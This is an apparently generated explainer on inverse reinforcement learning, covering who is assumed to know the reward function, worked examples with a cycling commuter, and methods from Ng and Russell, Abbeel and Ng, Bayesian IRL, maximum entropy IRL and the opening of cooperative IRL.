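# Does inverse reinforcement learning assume that the reward function is known?

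## Who is assumed to know the reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from how they behave. It represents what they want as a reward function, a rule that gives every state or action a number, which an agent tries to accumulate. The learner, the system that does the inferring, does not know the reward function at the start. But nearly all IRL methods assume that the demonstrator, the person or machine whose behaviour the learner observes, already knows the reward function and acts on it perfectly or at least fairly well.

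Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes its name from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent is given a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an example: a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a program can play against itself until it surpasses the best human players. Nobody has a ready-made scoring rule like this for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so IRL starts from a record of someone doing the task and infers a reward function that would explain what they did.

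### A worked example

A cyclist rides to work each morning by either the main road or a canal path. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (her location and the traffic), actions (which way to turn), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An optimal policy yields the most reward on average.

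Suppose the cyclist receives a reward of −1 for every minute of riding and a further −w for every minute in heavy traffic. The main road takes 10 minutes, all in heavy traffic, and the canal path takes 15 minutes with no traffic. Ignoring the discount factor, her total reward is −10 − 10w on the main road and −15 on the canal path. The main road is better by 5 if w is 0, and the canal path is better by 5 if w is 1. The cyclist uses w to choose her route, but an observer sees only which route she takes.

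Real people do not take the better route every single morning, so many methods use a softer rule. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the sum runs over all actions b available to her, and β measures how close to optimal she is. Her behaviour is random at β = 0 and approaches optimal as β grows (*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). With β = 0.2, a cyclist who minds traffic (w = 1) takes the canal path on about 73% of mornings, and one who does not (w = 0) takes it on about 27%.

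Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives a rule of this form in two ways (its Q also allows for randomness in later choices). The two derivations make different assumptions about what the demonstrator knows. In the version common in machine learning, she receives a bonus for varying her choices, so she randomises. Economists instead assume that she always picks the best option after adding to each one a random shock, such as this morning's headwind, that she can see and the observer cannot. Kang proves that, when the scales of the two models are matched, an observer cannot distinguish them from any record of behaviour. But if the economists' version is right, a learner that had recovered the whole reward function would still lack information about the shocks that affected her choices on any given day.

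The learner can use her choices to compute a posterior, its probability distribution over reward functions after seeing the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) did this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by combining prior knowledge with a demonstrator's actions. If the learner starts out treating w = 0 and w = 1 as equally likely, one morning on the canal path raises the probability of w = 1 to 73%, and three such mornings in a row raise it to 95%. A learner that then plans as if w = 1 were certain has replaced the posterior with a point estimate, a single reward function that it treats as the true one, and the remaining 5% probability that w = 0 no longer affects what it does.

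### Five senses of "known"

Taken literally, "the reward is known" means that the learner receives the reward function as an input, which IRL rules out by definition. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as finding the reward function that best explains the demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward. Some related methods do give the learner the reward. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner has the reward and infers the constraints that the demonstrator follows while pursuing it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) works this way, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the same distinction from IRL. For example, such a learner would know that a cyclist wants to arrive quickly and would have to discover that she never rides on the pavement.

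IRL normally assumes that the demonstrator knows the reward function. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the problem as inferring a reward function from a policy that someone computed from that same function. But the cyclist need not be able to name w, or ever have thought about it, as long as her choices are the best or likely ones under w. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) explicitly assumes a human who cannot communicate her reward function to the agent but can demonstrate optimal behaviour and tell when the agent's behaviour falls short.

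Then there is knowledge of the reward's form without its values. The commonest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of states and actions:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

The learner knows the features φ and has to find the weights w. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes that the features are known and calls this standard. For the cyclist, it means knowing that only minutes and traffic matter to her. This is a strong assumption, because if she takes the canal path to see the herons, no value of w is right. Amin and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the learner has a set of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. Economists sometimes assume more, and fix the actual reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value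 is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong rewards.

In another sense of "known", both parties know a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, before either acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes this shared prior in an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's reward. The reward parameter is drawn at random at the start, and only the human observes it. Because she also knows the prior, she can choose actions that inform the robot, given its starting beliefs. Older Bayesian IRL needs only the learner to have a prior, and the demonstrator, such as the cyclist, may not know that anyone is recording her route.

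Finally, a system may infer a reward function and from then on treat it as true. Arora and Doshi note that a second agent can use a learned reward unchanged if it shares the demonstrator's environment, actions and goals. They give the example of a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward function over 24 features, which researchers had inferred from an expert pilot's flying. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference function for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. These systems "know" the reward in the sense that they have one and maximise it, but it may not be the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng (2004) show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's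 own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

### Who knows what in four settings

| Setting | Who has the reward function at the start | What the learner receives | What the learner ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The designer, who specifies it | The function itself, or only a number after each action | A policy |
| Classical IRL | The demonstrator, who acts on it | Demonstrations, and usually the dynamics, the features and a human model | A point estimate of the reward, or a posterior |
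| Assistance game | The human, who observes it | The human's actions, the dynamics and a prior that both parties know | A belief about the reward, which it revises as the two act |
| Training on human ratings | The raters, in so far as one reward function lies behind their judgements | Ratings or comparisons of outputs | A reward model, which then serves as the reward in further training |

Kang describes the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning as a fixed and known input, but Arora and Doshi point out that the agent may never see the function. It acts, receives a number, and learns from these numbers. In chess, the programmer knows the whole scoring rule, but the program could learn from just the result of each game. A learner in classical IRL gets neither the reward function nor the numbers. Kang describes its data as states, actions and next states.

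The bottom row covers how developers train chatbots on people's preferences. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat text generation as an MDP with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, but no outside rule gives a score for helpfulness. Developers instead train a network, called a reward model, on human judgements to score outputs. In Sun and van der Schaar's classification, this differs from IRL mainly in using people's stated preferences between outputs as data rather than demonstrations of the task.

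### What the learner is given

In classical IRL, the learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward function. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise gives the learner the transition function but not the reward. In the cyclist example, the learner has the map, the timing of the lights and the length of every stretch of road, including roads she never uses. It needs this information because Q in the choice formula depends on where each action leads. Without it, the learner could see her turn left but could not work out what she gave up by not turning right.

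The discount factor is usually assumed to be known as well. Learners also usually assume what economists call rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs about the consequences of her actions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption. If the cyclist wrongly believes that the main road is closed, her choice of the canal path carries no information about how she feels about traffic, but a learner that relies on rational expectations will infer that she dislikes it.

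The last item is a human model, the learner's assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. In the classical model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert", the demonstrator maximises her reward as though no learner were present. They treat the Boltzmann rule as a noisy variant of this model.

Researchers have relaxed several of these assumptions. Arora and Doshi discuss extensions in which the learner has an incomplete model of the environment. Sun and van der Schaar describe offline IRL, where the learner has a fixed record of behaviour, does not know the dynamics, and cannot experiment to see what would have followed from behaviour outside the record.

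Behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once, though, so researchers always have to fix some of these to infer the rest. IRL typically fixes the beliefs and infers the reward. In research on professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust mention, Anderson and colleagues instead took the server's reward as given (1 for winning the game, 0 otherwise) and inferred what the servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

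### How the misreading arises

Part of the confusion comes from calling the reward function "unknown" without saying who doesn't know it. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces IRL by supposing that the expert is trying to optimise an MDP "whose reward function is unknown". Adding "to the learner" would make the sentence correct, but as written it seems to describe an expert pursuing a goal she does not know.

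The opposite mistake is to assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator knows. When The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer on IRL, discusses the case where the learner has only sampled trajectories, it lists "states, actions, and rewards" among the things we know. The phrase may be carried over from ordinary reinforcement learning, where trajectories do include rewards, but it cannot be right for IRL. The explainer is describing methods from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which aims to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. There would be little to extract if the data already included the rewards. Two of the paper's three algorithms do assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, but a policy only specifies what she does in each state. The learner still has to infer the reward that makes it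 optimal.

Introductions to IRL papers add to the confusion. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), for instance, motivates IRL by saying in its background section that a key assumption of reinforcement learning is a reward function that is known or specified by the designer. A hurried reader can easily attribute this assumption to IRL. Evaluation can also confuse readers. Arora and Doshi describe inverse learning error, a measure of the gap in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, with both values calculated from the true reward. The experimenter needs the true reward to use this measure, so a reward function can appear throughout a paper's results even though the learner never had access to it.

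Amin, Jiang and Singh state explicitly what the agent knows about the reward function. Their agent carries out a series of tasks for one human, and in each task the reward to maximise is θ⋆ + R. R is specific to the task, such as completing a parallel park. θ⋆ is what the human cares about in every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. The agent knows R, the dynamics of each task and a set of candidates for θ⋆, but θ⋆ itself is private to the human. They remark that if the agent knew θ⋆, the concerns of their paper would be resolved. It could then add θ⋆ to R, compute the best policy for each new task and never surprise the human. Because it doesn't know θ⋆, it may park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars, and the human then has to demonstrate what it should have done.

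## Why the reward was treated as unknown, and how it was estimated (1964 to 2008)

Engineers worked backwards from behaviour to goals decades before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, starts from a control law, a fixed rule for turning measurements of a machine into commands, and looks for every performance index that would make this law optimal. A performance index is a running total of costs, so minimising it is equivalent to maximising total reward if each reward is a cost with its sign reversed. Kalman solved the problem completely for linear machines with one control variable, a linear control law and quadratic costs, which grow with the square of an error or a command.

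Suppose that when a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, a controller moves it back at 2x metres per second. Suppose also that the cost per second is qx² for being off centre plus ru² for moving sideways at speed u. The best control law is then to move back at √(q/r) times x, so the observed factor of 2 implies that q = 4r. An engineer can infer this ratio but not the individual values, because q = 4 and r = 1 would produce the same driving as q = 8 and r = 2.

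Kalman's problem does not require anyone to know the performance index. The car's designer may have found the factor of 2 by trial and error, without thinking about costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, where the commands depend only on the current state, is optimal for some quadratic index, provided the index can include a term that multiplies the state by the control. Within this class an engineer can always find a goal that fits, so finding one is not evidence that anyone was pursuing it. Other engineers of the period applied the inverse problem to people operating manual controls, and they had to assume that a human operator tries to optimise something.

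Economists make the same assumption about the people they study. Rawat and Rust trace the economic version of the problem to McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices, which Rust extended in 1987 to sequences of choices (dynamic discrete choice). Rust's estimation method has two loops. The outer loop sets values for the reward's unknown parameters, and the inner loop solves the whole decision problem for those values and computes the probability of each choice. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

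Economists want to know the reward because it lets them predict behaviour under policies that no government has tried. Denmark has had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and because the tax had hardly varied, economists could not tell directly from past data what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel made most citizens better off, raised total tax revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In this work, the economists have to infer preferences that the car owners already know.

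### Two reasons to infer a reward

Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Ramachandran and Amir, he defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. This definition assumes that the agent is already optimising a reward function.

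Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave two reasons for wanting a solution. One was scientific, to find out what reward function a natural system optimises. Abbeel and Ng mention research on movement in which simple reward functions explained complicated behaviour. For example, researchers explained primates' limb movements by supposing that primates minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Researchers usually constructed such functions by hand, but IRL offered a way to infer them from data. Ramachandran and Amir add the example of a poker program that infers how much an opponent values money and which hands the opponent likes.

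The other, practical reason is that designers often cannot write down a reward for the task they have in mind. Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving, where a driver weighs a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, avoids changing lanes too often and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could weight these factors correctly. They remark that the true reward might be easy to state in English as "personal happiness", but that no one knows how to write happiness as a function of the positions of cars. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the machine behaved as they wanted.

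Neither reason applies if the learner already has the reward function. A biologist who knew what an animal was optimising would not need to infer it. An engineer who could write down the reward for driving would give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning program. Demonstrations might still help that program learn faster, but they would not be needed to work out the reward.

Researchers give practical reasons for inferring a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's actions. Abbeel and Ng point out that a car cannot repeat a recorded drive, because the traffic is different each time. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, and that a learner that knows the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

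### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows this policy, and P_a the table for some alternative action a in each state. The value of a state, V, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator goes next:

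V = R + γP₁V

Here γ is the discount factor, and V and R are lists with one entry per state. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the demonstrator's action leads to at least as much value as any alternative:

R + γP₁V ≥ R + γP_aV

As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, derives it, the R on each side cancels, because the demonstrator collects the current state's reward whatever it does next. Dividing by γ and substituting for V leaves the condition:

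(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every alternative action a and in every state

R is the only unknown in this expression, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities in R. Any R that satisfies them makes the policy optimal.

The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The demonstrator switches whenever it is in A and stays whenever it is in B, so it always ends up in B. Its values are

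V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ)

V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ)

In both states, the demonstrator's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A. The condition is therefore V(B) ≥ V(A) in both cases. Subtracting one value from the other gives V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A), so the whole condition reduces to

R(B) ≥ R(A)

If we write each reward function as the pair (R(A), R(B)), the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal for (0, 1), (−5, 100) and (0, 0). The all-zero reward fits any behaviour, because an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer one to another. More observation would not help, since the learner already knows what the demonstrator does in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out the reward.

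The difference between these candidates matters when the learner has to act somewhere new. Suppose the learner can also go to a third state, C, with a known reward of 50 per step. The learner should go to C and stay there if the true reward is (0, 1), but should stay in B if the true reward is (−5, 100).

### Choosing one reward by its margin

Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy, and dealt with it by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The intuition is that a demonstrator who chose one action probably had a definite reason to prefer it. In Brown University's lecture slides on the method (2024), the objective is a sum, over all states and alternative actions, of how much more value the demonstrator's action leads to than the alternative. Making all the rewards larger would increase this sum without limit, so the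 method caps the size of each reward. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours simple reward functions in which most states have zero reward.

In the two-state example, the demonstrator's action leads to an advantage of R(B) − R(A) in each of the two states. If the rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the learner therefore maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

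For any λ below 2, the estimated reward is (−1, 1). For any λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the advantage and the estimate is again all zeros. In both cases, the estimate does not depend on how strongly the demonstrator prefers B, so a demonstrator who finds B slightly nicer than A and one who would do anything to avoid A produce the same estimate.

Ng and Russell presented the margin as a heuristic. It gives the learner a single usable reward that a computer can find quickly by linear programming. Ramachandran and Amir later proved that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the method is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which treats rewards near zero as most likely. Where the demonstrations don't determine the reward, the learner relies on an assumption about what rewards are usually like. The accuracy of the estimate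 depends on this assumption, which the demonstrations cannot test.

### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by promising only to match the demonstrator's performance. They assume the usual weighted sum of known features, here k features of the state, with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. They then define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

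μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the average total reward of a policy is w · μ(π), the same weights applied to these totals. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same average total reward under every w, including the true one.

Suppose the cyclist from earlier takes the canal path on 7 mornings out of 10 and the main road on the other 3. She averages 13.5 minutes of riding and 3 minutes of heavy traffic, so her average reward is −13.5 − 3w. A learner that also takes the canal path 70% of the time gets the same average reward whatever w is, so it can match her performance without knowing w.

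In a larger problem the learner cannot find a matching policy by inspection, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for one:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

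Step 2 is the IRL step because it guesses a reward that would explain why the demonstrator did better. The guess only has to direct the search. When the algorithm stops, no weights make the demonstrator better than every policy in the collection by more than ε. So under the true weights, at least one policy is at most ε worse than the demonstrator's. The algorithm does not identify which one, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the demonstrator's.

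Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a limited number of rounds. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the demonstrator's performance if the learner sees at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a 95% probability and a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward), the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations. This number is enough in the worst case, and their experiments needed far fewer.

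One of these experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, with rewards in about a tenth of the blocks. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action wherever the demonstrations showed one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more. When Abbeel and Ng gave their learner the locations of the rewards but not their sizes, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

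For the driving task, either Abbeel or Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane. The demonstrator spent 59.8% of the (discounted) time in the right lane and had no collisions, while the learned policy spent 60.4% there and almost never collided. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%, and the algorithm gave collisions the largest positive weight of any feature that Abbeel and Ng list. The method thus worked for harmful goals as well as safe ones, because it tries to match the demonstrator's performance whatever the demonstrator wants.

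The experiment also shows that the weights can be far from the demonstrator's aims. In a fifth style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any in the way. The algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight (0.0094), which treats them as slightly desirable, although the demonstrator was only ignoring the other cars. Abbeel and Ng found the weights sensible on the whole, but their theory gives no guarantees about them. They also could not measure performance by the true reward, because nobody had written one down.

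The guarantee is only that the learner will roughly match the demonstrator, so a learner trained on bad driving will drive about as badly. The guarantee weakens if the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about, such as the cyclist's herons. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss then grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

### Keeping a probability for every reward

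Ramachandran and Amir objected to the search for a single answer. They describe a small MDP in which the demonstrator's policy keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to one of three states (itself or two others). A high reward in any of the three would explain the policy, and the observations give no reason to settle on one. Their learner therefore keeps a posterior over reward functions:

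P(R | observations) ∝ exp(α · Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) · P(R)

Here P(R) is the prior. The other factor is the Boltzmann rule from the cyclist's example, without a normalising constant and with β replaced by α, the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. The learner does not need to know the whole policy, but the demonstrator must be trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and must follow the same policy over time.

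The rule also weakens the case for the all-zero reward, which had satisfied Ng and Russell's condition as well as any other. In the two-state example, take α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the learner sees the demonstrator switch from A and then stay in B. Under (0, 0), both actions are equally likely in each state, so the probability of seeing this pair of choices is 25%. It is about 51% under (0, 1) and almost 100% under (−5, 100). Behaviour that looks purposeful is therefore evidence against the all-zero reward. But it also favours ever larger gaps between the rewards for A and B, and as long as the demonstrator makes no mistakes, only the prior limits the estimated gap.

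Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior that fits the task. A uniform prior suits a learner with no idea what to expect, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems where most states are worth little, and a prior with peaks at the low and high ends suits tasks with a few valuable goals. They could not calculate the posterior exactly, so their program samples from it. The program starts at a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change, which it accepts or rejects based on how probable the new function is compared with the current one. After enough steps, it visits each region of reward functions about in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

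They tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. Some demonstrators were programs that had learned from the reward by trial and error and had stopped a little short of the best policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. From the same demonstrations, the Bayesian method's estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less of that reward. All of these demonstrators made mistakes, which favours a method that expects them. The demonstrators were also simulated, so the experiment does not show whether human errors follow the Boltzmann rule.

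### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took up a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method. When a demonstrator is less than perfect, many different mixtures of policies produce the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing between them. One mixture might always avoid a certain street for no reason that the features could explain. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's feature totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible, which is to say the one with the highest entropy. Where the outcome of each action is certain, this distribution has a simple form:

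P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f is the path's feature totals, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

To find the weights, the learner compares the demonstrator's average feature totals with those its current weights predict, and changes the weights to reduce the difference. The cyclist from the earlier example averages 3 minutes of heavy traffic a day. Suppose the penalty for each minute of riding and the earlier β of 0.2 are held fixed. Starting from w = 0, the learner predicts that she will take the main road on 73% of mornings and average 7.3 minutes in traffic, which is too high, so it raises w. At w = 1 it predicts 2.7 minutes, which is slightly too low. It settles at about w = 0.92, where it predicts 3 minutes.

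Ziebart and colleagues proved that when each action's outcome is certain, this adjustment has no false stopping points, so the learner can improve the weights step by step until it finds the best fit. When outcomes are random, they used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness properly by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

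The method also changes the model of human choice. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, a driver chooses between actions at each junction, whereas in Ziebart and colleagues' model, the driver chooses between complete paths. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, solely because of where the roads divide. The whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third. A learner that assumes the wrong model would mistake an effect of the road layout for the driver's preference.

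Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and 22 features describing the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns between roads. They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They estimated the feature weights from a fifth of the remaining trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

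| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin-based method (maximum margin planning) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction rule, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Junction-by-junction rule, cheapest path under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

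The maximum entropy method beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. But a program that chose the fastest route, without using any data about the drivers, already got 72.4% right, so learning the drivers' preferences added 6.4 percentage points. The experiment measured only predictions, and no one could check the weights against the drivers' own preferences. The method also estimated a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, as if they shared one reward function.

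Ziebart and colleagues' method gives a probability to each path the driver might take, but it produces only a point estimate of the reward weights. Its probabilities therefore describe uncertainty about what the driver will do next. Unlike Ramachandran and Amir's, they don't measure uncertainty about what the driver wants.

### Acting on the average reward

A Bayesian learner keeps a posterior distribution over reward functions, but it still has to choose how to act, and the best policy may differ from one reward function to another. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the learner loses the least value on average if it follows the best policy for the mean of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

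The proof depends on the fact that, once a policy is fixed, its value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights are how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and they do not depend on which reward function is true:

V(π, R) = d(π) · R

Here d(π) is the list of discounted visits. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

E[V(π, R)] = d(π) · E[R]

The left side is the policy's average performance across all the rewards the learner treats as possible, and the right side is its performance under the mean reward. The two are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both.

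After one morning on the canal path, the learner in the cyclist example is 73% sure that w = 1, so its mean value for w is 0.73. The main road then has an expected reward of −10 − 7.3 = −17.3, against −15 for the canal path, so the learner takes the canal path. A learner that was certain that w = 0.73 would make the same choice, both here and for any other set of routes scored by minutes and traffic.

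The spread of the posterior still influences the mean. A learner that gives w = 0 a probability of 73% and w = 4 a probability of 27% has a mean of 1.08, and takes the canal path even though, by its own estimate, the main road is probably better. The mean is safer here than the most probable reward because it takes account of an unlikely but serious penalty. Once the learner has calculated the mean, though, its uncertainty no longer affects what it does. Ramachandran and Amir's program samples thousands of reward functions and returns their average, so the agent that acts on the result has a single fixed reward function, as it would with Ng and Russell's method.

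This is the best an agent can do if it can learn nothing more about the reward. The proof covers only policies that the agent chooses with its present beliefs, not those that let its actions depend on evidence it gathers later. Suppose a learner gives w = 0 and w = 1 equal probability and has to choose a route for the cyclist. Its mean value for w is 0.5, so both routes have an expected reward of −15. If it could first ask her whether she minds traffic, it would take the main road when she does not, for a reward of −10, and the canal path when she does, for −15. Its expected reward would rise to −12.5, so asking would be worthwhile if it inconvenienced her less than two and a half more minutes of riding would. A learner that had replaced its beliefs with the fixed value w = 0.5 would expect to gain nothing from asking.

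## A human who knows the reward and a robot that knows it does not (2016)

A learner that can ask the cyclist whether she minds traffic does more than observe her, and if it is going to choose her routes, she has a reason to answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their 2016 model around this relationship. They wanted machines whose actions serve the people around them, and they argued that having a robot act on a reward function inferred by plain IRL has two flaws as a way to achieve this.

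The first problem is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. If the human goes to the coffee machine every morning, IRL can correctly infer that she wants coffee. But a robot that adopted the inferred reward would try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, so that when it learns that she wants coffee, it brings her some.

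The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, but an efficient demonstration can be a poor lesson. A person making herself a cup of coffee has no reason to open the cupboard with the backup supplies, or to show what to do if the pot stays on the heating plate too long. A good teacher would do both. The robot might also ask what a button is for, or practise making coffee under her guidance, even if the result is undrinkable. Standard IRL allows for none of this. If she opened the cupboard only to show the robot what was inside, a robot that expected efficient behaviour would have to conclude that she valued opening it.

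### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' alternative is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is an MDP with two players, a human and a robot. The reward function has the form

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ is a reward parameter that stands for what the human wants. At the start, chance draws the first state and θ from the prior that both players know, and only the human observes θ. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did, and both receive the same reward. θ stays the same throughout.

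The robot knows the formula for R, the possible values of θ and how likely each one was at the start. It lacks only the value that the human observed. It cannot learn θ from its own reward, because in the formal definition its policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen. If it could observe its reward after each step, it could find out what the human wanted by trial and error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

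Economists study a similar situation, in which an employer sets pay so that an employee with different desires will act in the employer's interest. The robot, however, has no desires that conflict with the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that any misalignment in their game comes entirely from the robot's ignorance of θ. Because the two players share a reward, the game also needs no added bonus for teaching or learning. The human benefits from teaching whenever the robot's better help later outweighs the reward lost during the lesson.

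### Why the robot's belief is enough

Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, that yields the most reward on average. This is usually extremely hard when two agents share a reward but see different things, because each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. But in a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which the human receives once, at the start.

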